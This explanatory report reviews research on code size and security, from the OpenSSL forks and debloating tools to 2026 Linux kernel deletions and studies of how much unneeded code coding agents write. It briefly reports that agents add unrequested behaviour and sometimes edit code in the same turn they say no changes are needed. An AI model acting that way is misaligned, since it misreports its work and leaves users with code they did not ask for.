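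The 2021 paper also estimates that four OpenSSL versions each introduced between 0.8 and 1.8 CVEs per thousand lines of net growth, with an average of 1.2. Blessing and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.8 between growth and new CVEs, but the correlation calculated from their published figures is 0.4, and four versions are too few for either to be reliable. The average is five to nine times the number of vulnerabilities that the forks removed per thousand deleted lines, largely because people had already found and fixed many of the flaws in the old code. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, since a version that replaces old lines contains more new code than its net growth shows. Still, it suggests that avoiding unnecessary code in the first place prevents more vulnerabilities than deleting it years later.

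These libraries were written in C, and 37% of the vulnerabilities in the 2021 study were memory errors, which are rarer in Python and JavaScript. Deleting code in those languages should therefore remove fewer vulnerabilities per line. All three libraries also grew after 2014, and by 2020 LibreSSL was about as big as OpenSSL had been when Heartbleed was disclosed.

### Letting a tool decide what to cut

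The fork teams chose their deletions by hand. Debloating tools try to automate the choice for someone who needs only some of a program's features. They differ in detail, but the usual procedure is:

1. The user says which features to keep, by supplying example runs or by fixing the program's settings.
2. The tool works out which code those features use. A dynamic tool runs the examples and records what executes. A static tool reads the code without running it and follows every call that could happen.
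3. The tool deletes or disables everything else.
4. The user tests the smaller program and, if something is missing, adds examples and starts again.

Suppose someone wants a file-archiving program to unpack archives but never create them, and supplies twenty intact archives as examples. A dynamic tool will delete the code for creating archives, as intended, but it will also delete the code that rejects damaged archives, because that code never ran. The program is then smaller but easier to attack. A static tool would keep the check because the unpacking code might call it, but for the same reason it would keep a lot of code the user will never need.

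*Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation* (2026) broadly describes existing dynamic tools as removing the most code but breaking programs, and static tools as preserving behaviour but removing little. It proposes comparing the results of both kinds of tool with versions of the same programs that people have reduced by hand, so that researchers can see what a tool wrongly kept or removed.

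Tools that remove code from programs usually break them. *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (2023) tested ten tools on twenty programs and used a program called DIFFER to compare the behaviour of the original and reduced versions. Only 13% of the attempts produced a sound and robust program. The tools also didn't typically make programs significantly more secure by the study's measures.

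Researchers have often judged debloating by counting gadgets, a measure that needs some care. A gadget is a short run of instructions already present in a program. An attacker who has found a memory error but cannot insert their own code can chain gadgets together to make the program do what they want, so a program with fewer gadgets seems harder to attack.

Brown and Pande (2019), in *Is Less Really More?*, showed that reducing the number of gadgets in a program doesn't necessarily make it safer. Debloating reduced the number in every case they examined, but in a significant number of cases it also introduced new gadgets that made the program less secure. This can happen because changing a program's source causes the compiler to generate and arrange the remaining instructions differently. An attacker needs only one working chain of gadgets, so a program can become easier to exploit if debloating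 removes 500 useless gadgets but adds the one that the chain was missing.

Brown and Pande propose four better measures: what an attacker could compute with the available gadgets, how easy those gadgets are to use, whether especially useful kinds are present, and whether gadgets stay in the same place after debloating. In one case study, they used these measures to spot the harm debloating had done and repeated the debloating until they had reduced it.

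These findings are consistent with the OpenSSL result, because the fork study counted vulnerabilities, whereas gadgets matter only to an attacker who already has a vulnerability to exploit. The debloating studies do show that inferring from a set of runs that code is unneeded is unreliable. Anyone who prunes an agent's patch by rerunning its tests faces the same problem.

### Deleting dead code across a company

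Google and Meta delete code automatically on a much larger scale, and they avoid some of these failures by targeting unused code. Google's system, Sensenmann, proposes more than 1,000 deletions a week and has removed nearly 5% of the company's C++, according to Norman (2023) on Google's testing blog. Meta's *Automating product deprecation* (2023) reports that the company's system, SCARF, deleted over 100 million lines in five years.

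Both companies look at how code is actually used as well as at the code itself. According to besthub.dev's summary of Google's post, Sensenmann checks logs of when each internal program last ran and proposes deleting those that have not run for a long time. A block-list exempts code such as examples that nobody is supposed to run and programs that leave no logs.

A library whose only remaining user is its own test can still look needed, so Sensenmann treats a library and its tests as one group and deletes them together or not at all. Meta's *automating dead code cleanup* (2023) describes SCARF, which combines static analysis with records of what happens when programs run and turns its findings into change requests. Sensenmann's proposals also go to code review, so a person can stop a bad one.

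The reasons for these projects were mostly to save effort and protect privacy. Norman notes that dead code costs money because automated tests keep running on it and engineers keep updating it. *Dead Code Removal at Meta* (2023) mentions users' expectations of privacy and engineers' efficiency, and found little earlier research on removing dead code at this scale. The two systems are good evidence that a large organisation can delete code about as routinely as it writes it, but they don't show that deletion reduces vulnerabilities, which would require counting vulnerabilities before and after.

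### The Linux kernel in 2026

Linux kernel maintainers deleted a lot of old code in 2026, and they often gave a new reason: AI tools kept reporting bugs in it.

The largest of these removals came in April, when Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, accepted a set of deletions from the networking maintainer Jakub Kicinski. Slashdot's *Linux Drops ISDN Subsystem and Other Old Network Drivers* gives the total as 138,161 lines. The deleted code included 14 drivers for old network cards and support for ISDN telephone lines and the amateur radio protocols.

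Kicinski explained, in text that Torvalds kept in the merge message, that this code had long been a burden because an automated tester kept finding bugs in it and beginners kept trying to fix them. With language models adding to the load, the code had to "find a dedicated owner or get deleted". The code for NFC, the short-range wireless used in contactless payments, was kept because somebody offered to help maintain it. *Kernel code removals driven by LLM-created security reports* describes the removals as an alternative to dealing with the reports.

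More removals followed. Privacy Guides' *Linux Removes Support for Legacy AppleTalk Protocol in Response to AI Patches* (2026) covers one in June. In November Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, deleted 8,931 lines that supported VME, an old standard for connecting circuit boards. He wrote that nobody used the driver and that language models kept searching it for security bugs. Rudra's *GKH Deleted a Driver from Linux Kernel* (2026) points out that neither the patch nor the request to merge it shows what the models had found. The deletion certainly saved maintainers some work, but it may not have removed any real vulnerabilities.

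Some code was removed for reasons other than AI. Phoronix reports that the kernel version that dropped ISDN also dropped several input drivers simply because the hardware was decades old. Rudra describes a September proposal to delete deprecated code for old 32-bit Arm processors.

Vulnerability reports have made unused code more work to keep. According to Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026), each kernel release used to fix about 500 CVEs and now fixes almost four times as many, often minor ones in old or obscure drivers. A driver that nobody touched used to take maintainers very little work. Now any line of code can lead to a report that somebody has to read, even if no attacker could ever exploit the flaw. The same is true of surplus code that an agent wrote last week.

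Some developers thought the April deletions went too fast. One complained that users had too little time to come forward, and Torvalds replied that the project could easily bring back individual drivers if they had actual users. Andrew Lunn, another networking developer, said this would only require reverting the deletion, ideally with a named volunteer to maintain the driver. Within a month, the driver for the 3c509 network card returned after someone offered to maintain it. Torvalds had fond memories of the card and was not unhappy to see the driver back. The code was still old, but someone would now handle its bug reports. Maintainers evidently had limited attention, and deleting code was one way to reduce the demands on it.

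Deletion can also leave some people worse off. Thorsten Leemhuis, a kernel developer, started a discussion about the April removals. One participant worried that people who still need a deleted driver will stay on an old kernel and "happily be vulnerable", because they will miss later security fixes. Another asked about older kernels that are still in use and contain the deleted code. Leemhuis wasn't sure whether the outstanding reports described real vulnerabilities or only possible ones that nobody had cared enough to check.

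The flood of reports also continued after the April deletions. On 21 May Kicinski wrote that the "craziness continues with no end in sight" and sent another unusually large batch of changes. This is weak evidence about whether deleting code helped, since reports were rising anyway and might have been worse without the deletions.

### Unused code is not always unreachable

How much deleting code improves security depends on whether an attacker could have reached it, and even unused code may be reachable. A machine without a VME board will not normally run the VME driver, so deleting the driver does not make that machine safer. But on many Linux systems, an ordinary program can request a connection using an obscure network protocol, and the kernel will automatically load the code for it. An attacker who can already run programs on a server could therefore attack its amateur radio code, even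 if the server has no radio equipment. Similarly, if a company closes a product but leaves its web addresses working, attackers can still send requests even though the logs may show no customers.

This unused but reachable code is the best target for deletion, because removing it gives attackers fewer opportunities without taking away a feature anyone uses. The OpenSSL forks removed some of it, including SSLv2 support that a server might still have offered to anyone who connected. But LibreSSL also deleted code for other operating systems, which a Linux server would never have compiled. That gave auditors less to read but did not make the server safer. Blessing and colleagues do not separate these two kinds of deletion, so the 25% reduction in vulnerabilities may be too high or too low for any particular installation.

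Removing code that attackers cannot reach has been shown only to save maintainers effort. This can indirectly improve security if they spend the time saved on code that attackers can reach, but none of these cases includes data on whether they did.

The evidence on removing duplicates is thinner still. The nearest case is a series of 48 patches from October 2026, in which Torvalds removed the unsafe variants of two functions that the kernel uses to exchange data with ordinary programs. Maldonado (2026), in *Linus Torvalds retira funciones peligrosas del kernel Linux 7.4*, reports that the kernel became 801 lines shorter. Such variants don't check the memory address themselves, so a programmer who forgets to check it first can let an attacker read or overwrite the kernel's memory. Removing them keeps programmers from choosing the unsafe version by mistake, which is a good reason to expect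 fewer vulnerabilities but has little to do with the 801 lines. Merging two equally safe copies of a function would also save lines, but its main security benefit would be that a future repair has to be made only once.

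## Controlled tests of how much unneeded code agents write

Deleting surplus code years later is less effective than never adding it, so the amount agents write matters. A long patch may only mean the task was big, so researchers have looked for ways to tell how much of the change the task needed.

### Single functions with a known smallest fix

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, took 400 working Python functions from BigCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with tests, and deliberately broke each one. They made one or two small changes, such as turning "less than" into "less than or equal to", and kept the function only if it then failed its tests. The functions average about ten lines, and the smallest fix, undoing those changes, never touches more than two.

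The researchers measured edits in tokens, which here means the names, symbols and keywords that make up code. The distance between two versions of a function is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer version.

**excess edit distance = distance from the buggy code to the model's repair − distance from the buggy code to the smallest repair**

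Suppose a buggy function has 100 tokens and the smallest fix replaces one of them, a distance of 0.01. A model makes the same fix but also adds 100 tokens of new checks. Its version has 200 tokens, so the distance is 101/200, or about 0.5, and the excess is just under 0.5. An excess of that size can mean that half the function is new.

The excess averaged 0.195 across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, ranging from 0.06 for one setting of Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.44 for one of GPT-5. Larger models did not reliably make smaller edits, and more reasoning helped some models but not others.

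One of the bugs was an off-by-one error, and correcting that one line is enough to pass all five of the function's tests. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, which validated the input, converted data types, masked missing values and resampled a curve. Its version also passed all five tests. Zhu and colleagues gave the same function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60, so the task did not require a long answer.

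Rewrites on this scale were uncommon. In a larger set of 8,195 passing repairs from five leading models, about a third were no bigger than the smallest fix, and only 530 (6%) had an excess of 0.5 or more. GPT-5.5 labelled those 530 by kind of surplus, and a repair could have several labels.

| Kind of surplus | Share of the 530 repairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive checks | 64.2% | Handling for several new input formats, where the fix was to correct one check |
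| Rewritten data flow | 63.2% | A simple count of fruit rebuilt with explicit dictionaries and loops |
| Changed outputs or side effects | 34.7% | One JSON array written to a file that used to hold one record per line |
| New features | 23.6% | Extra lines, a legend and a grid on a plot |
| Backup data | 3.2% | A built-in word list in case the real one is unavailable |

Changed outputs probably cause the most trouble for people who use the code. A program that reads that file one record at a time would stop working, even though the repair passed its tests.

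The 64.2% for defensive checks depends partly on which models were in the sample. GPT-5.5 wrote 213 of the 530 repairs, and without them the share falls to 53%, while the share for rewritten data flow rises to 70%. Some of these checks could protect code that attackers can reach, so not all of them are waste.

Repairs with a large excess usually contained unnecessary edits. One reviewer examined 100 of them without knowing which model wrote each one, and judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits and 17 were reasonable alternative fixes. The reviewer could not decide about the other four.

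Two features of the experiment probably made the models edit more than a coding agent would. First, the request ended "Fix and complete my function", which could prompt a model to add things. Adding an instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible cut the average excess to 0.131. Second, the models replied with a block of code instead of editing a file. When a model has to write out the whole function, rewriting a line takes no more effort than copying it, whereas agents often replace only selected lines of a file.

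### Taking an agent's patch apart

Three Microsoft researchers tested agents on whole projects in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026). They ran 18 models in GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in Python projects, and DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages. They analysed 7,660 patches, all of which had passed their task's tests.

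To find out which parts of a patch the tests need, they:

1. split the patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, counting a new file as one block;
2. put one block back to how it was before the agent's change, leaving the rest of the patch in place;
3. reran the task's tests, and counted the block as needed if a test failed and unneeded if they all still passed;
4. restored the block and moved on to the next.

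**necessity precision = needed blocks ÷ all blocks**

In their worked example, a function called parse_date raises an error when given an empty string, and according to the bug report it should return nothing instead. The agent's patch has four blocks: a check on the input's type, the fix itself, a renamed variable and a line that writes to a debugging log. Only reverting the fix makes the test fail, so the necessity precision is 1/4.

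On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed slightly less code than the developers who originally did the tasks, with a ratio of 0.86 outside test files. Counting all lines outside test files, not just code, the ratio was 1.09. The ratio for whole patches was 2.33, but it overstates the difference because 60% of the lines the agents changed were in test files, while the developers' total leaves out their tests, which the benchmark stores separately.

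Goel and colleagues call all changes to test files, plus every unneeded block elsewhere, "extra edits". On SWE-bench Verified, 61% of the extra edits were tests, 21% were code, 13% were documentation and 5% were comments or formatting. Extra edits can still be useful. The benchmark overwrites test files before it grades a patch, so reverting the agent's tests could never make a patch fail.

The agents' tests were fairly good, and a project would usually want to keep tests like these. The researchers planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code, one at a time, and the agents' tests caught 68% of them. The existing tests in the same files caught 46%, and the benchmark's own tests caught 77%.

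In the average patch, 11% of the code blocks were unneeded. This understates the overall share, because patches with only one code block are common and automatically count as fully needed. The share of all blocks pooled across patches is more relevant to code volume, and for the SWE-bench Verified patches it was about 26% (3,987 of roughly 15,200). In the developers' patches, 14% of the blocks in the average patch were unneeded, compared with 33% of all blocks.

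Goel and colleagues had a model write short programs that ran the changed code with and without each unneeded block. Of the 3,559 blocks they could test this way, 89% changed the code's behaviour, for example by raising an error or suppressing one. The rest were inert, such as duplicates of existing checks. A reviewer therefore can't skip the unneeded blocks. If one suppresses the error that rejects a forged login token, it lets an attacker in.

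Very little of the unneeded code was left over from debugging. Only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded blocks came from steps in which the agent explored the project or tested an idea, while 83% came from steps in which it wrote what it presented as its solution. Automatically removing leftover print statements would therefore eliminate almost none of the unneeded code.

Models with similar success rates left different amounts of unneeded code. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each solved about 81% of the tasks, but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task and Gemini left 1.23.

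### Why the comparison with developers changes sign

Agents left slightly less unneeded code than developers when measured by the task's tests. They left more under a stricter check, because it also accounts for how the developer's finished version behaves.

If the tests pass without a block, the stricter check uses the probes again to compare three versions of the project: the agent's full patch, the same patch without the block, and the developer's patch. When the developer's version behaves like the full patch, the block counts as needed, because it does something that the developer's patch also does and the tests did not detect. This check reclassified as needed 35% of the agents' unneeded blocks that the researchers probed, but 84% of the developers'.

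| What makes a block count as needed | Unneeded in the average agent patch | Unneeded in the average developer patch |
|---|---|---|
| A test fails without it | 11.3% | 13.6% |
| A test fails, or the developer's version behaves the same way | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| A test fails, or behaviour changes at all | 2.2% | 3.0% |

The middle row favours the developers by design because their own version is the standard. Nearly any block of theirs that changes behaviour will match it, so they lose points mainly for code that does nothing. An agent also loses points for sensible behaviour that the developer happened not to choose. The bottom row applies the same standard to both and puts agents slightly ahead, but that standard is so lenient that most of the 60 lines GPT-5.4 added to fix one line would pass.

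In the stricter check, for 1,586 of the 3,559 probed blocks (45%), the developer's version behaved as if the block were absent. That is nearly one block of apparently unrequested behaviour for every four patches. Nobody has yet asked human reviewers whether they would want these blocks removed.

*Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should design coding agents around the people who use them. It also reports similar differences in an analysis of patches for SWE-bench Verified. Two models compared each passing patch with the developer's, and in 57% of cases both reported a difference in behaviour. The share was over half for every agent model and tended to be higher for more recent ones.

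One of the two judging models reported a difference in 66% of the patches and the other in 62%. If their judgements had been unrelated, both would have reported a difference in only about 41% of the patches, rather than the observed 57%, so they were probably responding to something real. But the 57% does not measure unneeded code, because some of the differences were omissions. About a fifth of the patches lacked something that the developer's version had, while just over a tenth made unrelated changes.

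Wang and colleagues also found that agents' patches were consistently longer than the developers', even for agents with high success rates. They used a model to attribute the extra length to five causes: overly defensive code, changes beyond the fix, excessive documentation, wordy implementation, and overengineering, such as adding a class the task does not need. They told the model to assume that the developer's patch was the best and smallest solution, so this analysis could not find that any of the extra lines were worth having.

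Documentation and comments may explain some of the difference from Goel and colleagues' result, a ratio that falls from 1.09 to 0.86 when they count only code. The two teams also studied different sets of models.

### Longer tasks

The tasks in DeepSWE are new features, and their patches have about six times as many blocks as those for SWE-bench Verified. Code made up 58% of the extra edits on these tasks, and tests made up 26%.

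In the average DeepSWE patch, 20% of the code blocks were unneeded, compared with 11% on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSWE's tasks are longer, but most of the difference comes from averaging by patch. A patch with only one code block automatically gets a perfect score, and DeepSWE probably has few of these. Among the code blocks whose origin Goel and colleagues could trace, about 24% were unneeded on DeepSWE, close to the 26% on SWE-bench Verified.

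Agents' DeepSWE patches contained at least 3.8 unneeded code blocks on average, compared with 0.6 for their SWE-bench Verified patches. The amount of unneeded code seems to grow roughly in proportion to the work agents take on. Developers did no better, since 21.5% of the blocks in their average DeepSWE patch were not needed to pass the same tests.

On DeepSWE, models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code. The rank correlation between the share of tasks a model solved and its necessity precision was −0.59 across 17 models, and −0.52 after adjusting for which tasks each had solved. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50% of the tasks, and 13% of the code blocks in its average patch were unneeded. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 68%, and 27% of the blocks in its average patch were unneeded. On SWE-bench Verified there was no clear relationship.

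One possible explanation is that agents cannot see the hidden tests. An agent that covers several readings of a vague requirement will pass more of those tests, but also leave more code that was not needed to pass them. Seventeen models are too few to establish this, but if it is right, making agents write less code could reduce the number of correct solutions.

The method can both overcount and undercount unneeded code. If a patch contains two copies of an essential check, both count as unneeded because either can be removed while the other stays, although the program needs one of them. But a new 500-line file counts as one needed block even if the tests use only 50 of its lines.

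The quality of the tests matters most. On SWE-bench Pro, a third benchmark, only about half of the code blocks in the average developer's patch were needed to pass the tests. Professional developers are unlikely to have written that much pointless code, so a team cannot assume it could safely delete a quarter of what its agents write.

### Agents building on their own code

In these experiments the agent stops after one task, but real projects keep changing. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) has agents write a program from scratch and then extend it several times. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files, then adds JavaScript and C++ support, searches based on code structure, automatic fixes, and support for three more languages. At each step it gets the new requirements and its earlier code, but no record of the previous conversation. If it took a shortcut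 early on, it has to build on that shortcut or undo it.

The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 steps in total, and the researchers ran 15 models on it. They measured two kinds of decline. The first, structural erosion, concerns complicated functions that keep absorbing new features. The measure weights each function by its cyclomatic complexity (roughly the number of decision points plus one) multiplied by the square root of its number of lines.

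**structural erosion = weight of the functions with complexity above 10 ÷ weight of all functions**

Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 20, which gives it a weight of 200, and ten 25-line functions with a complexity of 4, which weigh 20 each. Erosion is 200/400, or 50%. The agent then adds a feature to the big function, which grows to 144 lines and a complexity of 30. Its weight rises to 360, and erosion to 360/560, or 64%. If the agent had put the feature in new small functions, erosion would have fallen.

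Verbosity is about repetition and padding:

**verbosity = lines that are duplicated or match a wasteful pattern ÷ all lines**

The researchers wrote rules for 137 wasteful patterns, such as creating a variable only to use it once.

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions per program rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps. It wrote a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven command-line options, when a single helper function could have handled all seven. Telling agents to write cleaner code lowered erosion and verbosity at the start but mostly did not stop them from rising.

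Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python projects. The agents' programs averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for the open-source projects. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the open-source projects.

These comparisons call for caution because the people and the agents did different work. Agents added a major feature to a young program at every step, while the human data come from up to 30 randomly chosen commits in a project's history. The finding that agents' erosion grows five times as fast compares one such step with the gap between two sampled commits, which could contain a new feature or a trivial correction. A better comparison would have people solve the same 36 problems.

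The gap in verbosity may also be overstated, because the researchers chose some of the wasteful patterns after seeing them in agents' code. That choice can't explain why verbosity rose during a run, since duplication increased by 96% from start to finish while the density of wasteful patterns barely changed. Duplication also matters more for security, because every copy of a flaw has to be fixed separately.

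Most of these programs did not fully work. The best model passed every test at only 14.8% of the steps, and no model completed a whole problem. The decline that Orlanski and colleagues measured may therefore be less typical of software that a team would accept than what Goel and colleagues found in patches that had all passed their tests.

### Repeated requests to improve code

*Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents do when code needs little more work. Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does, and it has no natural end point. The study used 60 Java codebases that were already clean: 50 short algorithms of 13 to 229 lines and ten highly graded student programs of roughly 1,400 to 2,100 lines. For each codebase, a model playing a developer asked the agent ten times to refactor further, without saying what to change or why.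 The study tested five models this way, for a total of 3,000 requests.

The agents left the code unchanged in only 454 cases, or 15%. Before first declining to make a change, they had changed 8 to 31 times the original amount of code in the short algorithms, depending on the model, and 0.47 to 0.88 times the original amount in the student programs.

The contrast is smaller when measured in changed lines. The ratios correspond to about 800 to 3,100 changed lines for a 100-line algorithm and about 650 to 1,800 for the student programs. A vague request seems to produce a lot of editing whatever the size of the code, so small files have the highest ratios.

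Most of the measurable improvement came from the first request. Complexity and the number of warnings from a code-quality tool fell sharply, then levelled off. The agents kept adding code, and the classes became more dependent on one another. On the algorithms, Claude Opus 4.8 added 42 classes, methods and similar elements per codebase and deleted fewer than seven. GPT-5.4 added 48 and deleted 16, and on average it removed 13 elements that it had added earlier.

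Agents could resume editing after declining a request. Claude Opus 4.8 was the quickest to decline on the algorithms, after about three requests on average. When the requests continued, it started editing again, and its further changes totaled 6.7 times the size of the original code.

Jiang and colleagues also report that agents often edited code in the same turn they said it needed no more changes. On the student programs, Claude Opus 4.8 made an edit in 72% of the turns with such a statement. This result is less certain because the researchers used keywords to find the statements. A reply such as "the sorting method needs no further changes, so I tidied the input handling" could count as a contradiction when it isn't one. Across all the models, about 28% of the turns matched by keywords contained an edit, and the published figures do not separate real contradictions from keyword errors.

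It is debatable whether any of this editing was unneeded, since the user asked for it. Jiang and colleagues describe their simulated developer as a worst case, and they did not check whether the programs still worked after the edits. But a company could easily build the same arrangement by accident, with one model repeatedly prompting another to improve some code while nobody reads the results. The researchers also tested large open-source projects, where the changes were smaller relative to the project, but a single request could still alter thousands of lines.

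### How the results fit together

Zhu and colleagues found widespread over-editing, yet Goel and colleagues found that agents changed slightly less code than developers. Both can be right because Zhu and colleagues compared each repair with the smallest possible one, and developers write more than that too. A third of the developers' code blocks were not needed to pass the tests. An agent can therefore write much more than the minimum without writing more than a developer would.

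Code quality can also decline without any unneeded code. Suppose an agent adds a second login page by copying a 40-line login routine, and the task's tests use the copy. Reverting the copy makes a test fail, so the patch has perfect necessity precision, but the program now has 80 duplicated lines and higher verbosity. Conversely, an unneeded check in a small function may leave erosion and verbosity unchanged or even lower them.

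In the earlier example, agents wrote 10,000 lines a day and the team could read 4,000. If 60% of the agents' lines were tests, as on SWE-bench Verified, the team could just about read the other 4,000. Removing unneeded code would help much less than skipping the tests. If a quarter of those 4,000 lines were unneeded, deleting them would save the team 1,000 lines of reading a day. The team would still fall 5,000 lines behind each day if it wanted to read the tests too.

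None of these experiments counted vulnerabilities. If unneeded blocks are as long and as risky as other blocks, removing all of them would eliminate about a quarter of the vulnerabilities that agents introduce, and removing only those that fail the stricter check would eliminate about 15%. The effect could be smaller, because some of the unneeded blocks are input checks that make a program safer.

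It could also be larger, because flaws in unneeded code are harder to catch. When Goel and colleagues planted bugs in the agents' patches, the benchmark's tests detected 83% of those in needed code but only 31% of those in unneeded code. This gap is partly a result of the definition, since a block counts as unneeded if the tests still pass without it. Even so, the tests will probably miss a vulnerability in such a block.

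## Size, duplication and complexity in repositories that adopted agents

Several groups of researchers have followed open-source projects on GitHub as they adopted coding agents. The projects usually added more code, at least for a while, and became more complex. Much of the added complexity seems to come from the added code, but not all of it.

### Comparing adopters with similar projects

The adoption studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in projects that adopted an agent with the change over the same months in similar projects that did not.

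Suppose projects that adopt agents go from 1,000 new lines a month to 1,800, while similar projects without agents go from 1,000 to 1,200. The adopters' output grew by 80%, but it was expected to grow by 20% without agents, to 1,200 lines. The estimated effect of adoption is therefore 1,800 ÷ 1,200, or 50% more lines than expected.

This estimate is right only if the two groups would have changed in parallel without the agent. Researchers can check whether the groups changed in parallel in the months before adoption, but they cannot rule out that something else happened at the same time as adoption. If a startup hires three developers and gives them an agent on their first day, the estimate will include the developers' own work in the agent's effect.

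### The Cursor study

He, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, applied this method to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They searched GitHub for Cursor configuration files and treated the date one first appeared in a project as the date of adoption. They found 806 projects, most of which adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. They matched these with 1,380 projects that had no such file, used the same main programming language and had been about as active over the previous six months.

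The researchers counted the commits and the lines added each month. They also ran SonarQube, a static analysis tool that counts warnings and duplicated lines. It also scores the whole codebase for cognitive complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow.

Repositories that adopted agents added, on average, 29% more lines a month than expected. They added nearly four times the expected number in the first month and 48% more than expected in the second, but the gain after that was not significant. Static analysis warnings rose by 30% and complexity by 42%, and both were still high six months after adoption.

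The warnings predictably outlasted the burst of new code. Added lines are counted month by month, while warnings and complexity are measured across the whole project. A project that adds 20,000 lines in one month and then returns to its old pace still has those lines and any warnings in them.

### Whether complexity grew faster than the code

He et al. also fitted models that relate each month's warnings and complexity to codebase size, the previous month's level and whether the project had adopted Cursor. A codebase with 10% more lines had about 8% more warnings and 8% more complexity. With size held fixed, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings. The adopters had more warnings because they had more code. The older studies of human-written code found a similar pattern for vulnerabilities.

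Complexity rose by about 9% beyond what size explains (95% interval roughly 3% to 16%). The paper's discussion section gives this figure as 25%, but the published coefficient corresponds to 9%. It is less clear how the 9% relates to the 42% from the main analysis, because that analysis also controlled for lines of code and should already have removed some of the effect of growth. The 9% excludes any complexity carried over from the previous month, which may account for part of the gap.

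A later study supports the smaller number. In *Decoupling Code Complexity from Newcomer Participation*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) also used configuration files to identify 1,888 projects that had adopted an agent such as Cursor or Claude Code. They measured complexity per function, so a project does not score higher just for having more functions. After adoption, cognitive complexity per function rose by about 11% in Python projects, which they describe as a quarter of the earlier estimate. Cyclomatic complexity, which counts decision points, rose by 3 to 4% across all languages.

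An increase of about 10% would make each function somewhat slower to review, but this effect is modest compared with that of doubling the amount of code. Xu and colleagues found no sign that the increase drove away newcomers, who might be expected to struggle most with hard-to-read code.

### Whether the extra complexity slowed projects down

He et al. estimate that warnings and complexity later reduced the number of lines a project added. According to their coefficients, doubling a project's complexity would cut the lines it added in the following month by about 39%, and doubling its warnings would cut them by about a third. (The paper's text gives 64.5% and 50.3%, which do not follow from its table.) For the increases they measured, the reduction would be about 22% from complexity or 14% from warnings.

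The growth in complexity and warnings is too small to explain why the early burst of code ended. Complexity would have to roughly quadruple, or warnings grow almost sixfold, to cancel Cursor's boost in the same model. He et al. suspect that many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and used it less. Projects were still adding more lines than expected in months when people edited the Cursor configuration, which fits that explanation.

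Fewer added lines are also an ambiguous sign for security. A team may be adding less because nobody understands the code any more, or because it has started cleaning the code up.

### Autonomous agents and editor assistants

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu repeated the analysis in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) for agents that open their own pull requests. They used AIDev, a dataset of agents' pull requests on GitHub from *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025). They counted a project as an adopter from its first agent pull request if it eventually had at least ten.

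Agarwal and colleagues divided the projects that adopted autonomous agents by whether they showed signs of earlier AI code editor use. The 401 "agent-first" projects showed none. The other 117, called "editor-first", already had configuration files for an AI editor such as Cursor when the first agent pull request arrived. The table shows the average effects alongside those from the Cursor study.

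| Monthly outcome | Cursor adopters | Agent-first projects | Editor-first projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3% (not significant) | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Static analysis warnings | +30% | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Cognitive complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |
| Share of lines duplicated | +7% (not significant) | +8% (not significant) | −1% (not significant) |

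The agent-first projects produced more code as well as more commits, and their average commit became about 30% longer. GitHub's figures cover only pushes and commits, so they don't show whether the amount of code also grew.

Agent-first projects added about three times the expected number of lines in the month of adoption, and still added 49% to 109% more than expected over the next six months. The increase may have lasted partly because the rule about ten pull requests excludes projects that tried an agent once or twice and gave up. The Cursor study kept such projects if they had committed a configuration file.

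Agarwal and colleagues conclude that agents speed up a project only if it has not already used an AI editor. The evidence that agents don't speed up projects that have already used one is weak. The study compared 117 such projects with only 73 controls, and the 95% interval for the change in lines added runs from about −35% to +36%, so a substantial gain is still possible.

Complexity in the editor-first projects rose by 43% without a clear increase in added lines. It was already significantly higher than expected two months before the first agent pull request, so some of the rise could be due to the earlier AI editor, or to whatever led these teams to try one AI tool after another. The paper acknowledges isolated differences of this kind before adoption and calls them concerning.

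### Which projects count as adopters

Searching for configuration files misses many projects that use agents. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) re-examined the 518 projects from Agarwal and colleagues' study, of which 509 could still be traced. All 509 counted as adopters because they had at least ten agent pull requests, but 236 of them (46%) had no committed AI configuration. A search like the one He and colleagues or Xu and colleagues used would have missed those projects and might have placed some of them among the controls.

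Hidden agent use in the control group usually makes an effect look smaller than it is. He and colleagues tested for this by excluding projects with visible signs of other AI tools, and Cursor's estimated effects became somewhat stronger. They also found larger increases in warnings and complexity in projects where Cursor users wrote at least 80% of the commits. Both results are evidence that Cursor itself had an effect.

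*A Few Pages of Markdown* links configuration files to a smaller decline in code quality after agent adoption, but the projects that had these files were far more popular and more active than those without them. A team that writes careful instructions for its agent probably also reviews code carefully, so the files themselves may explain little of the difference.

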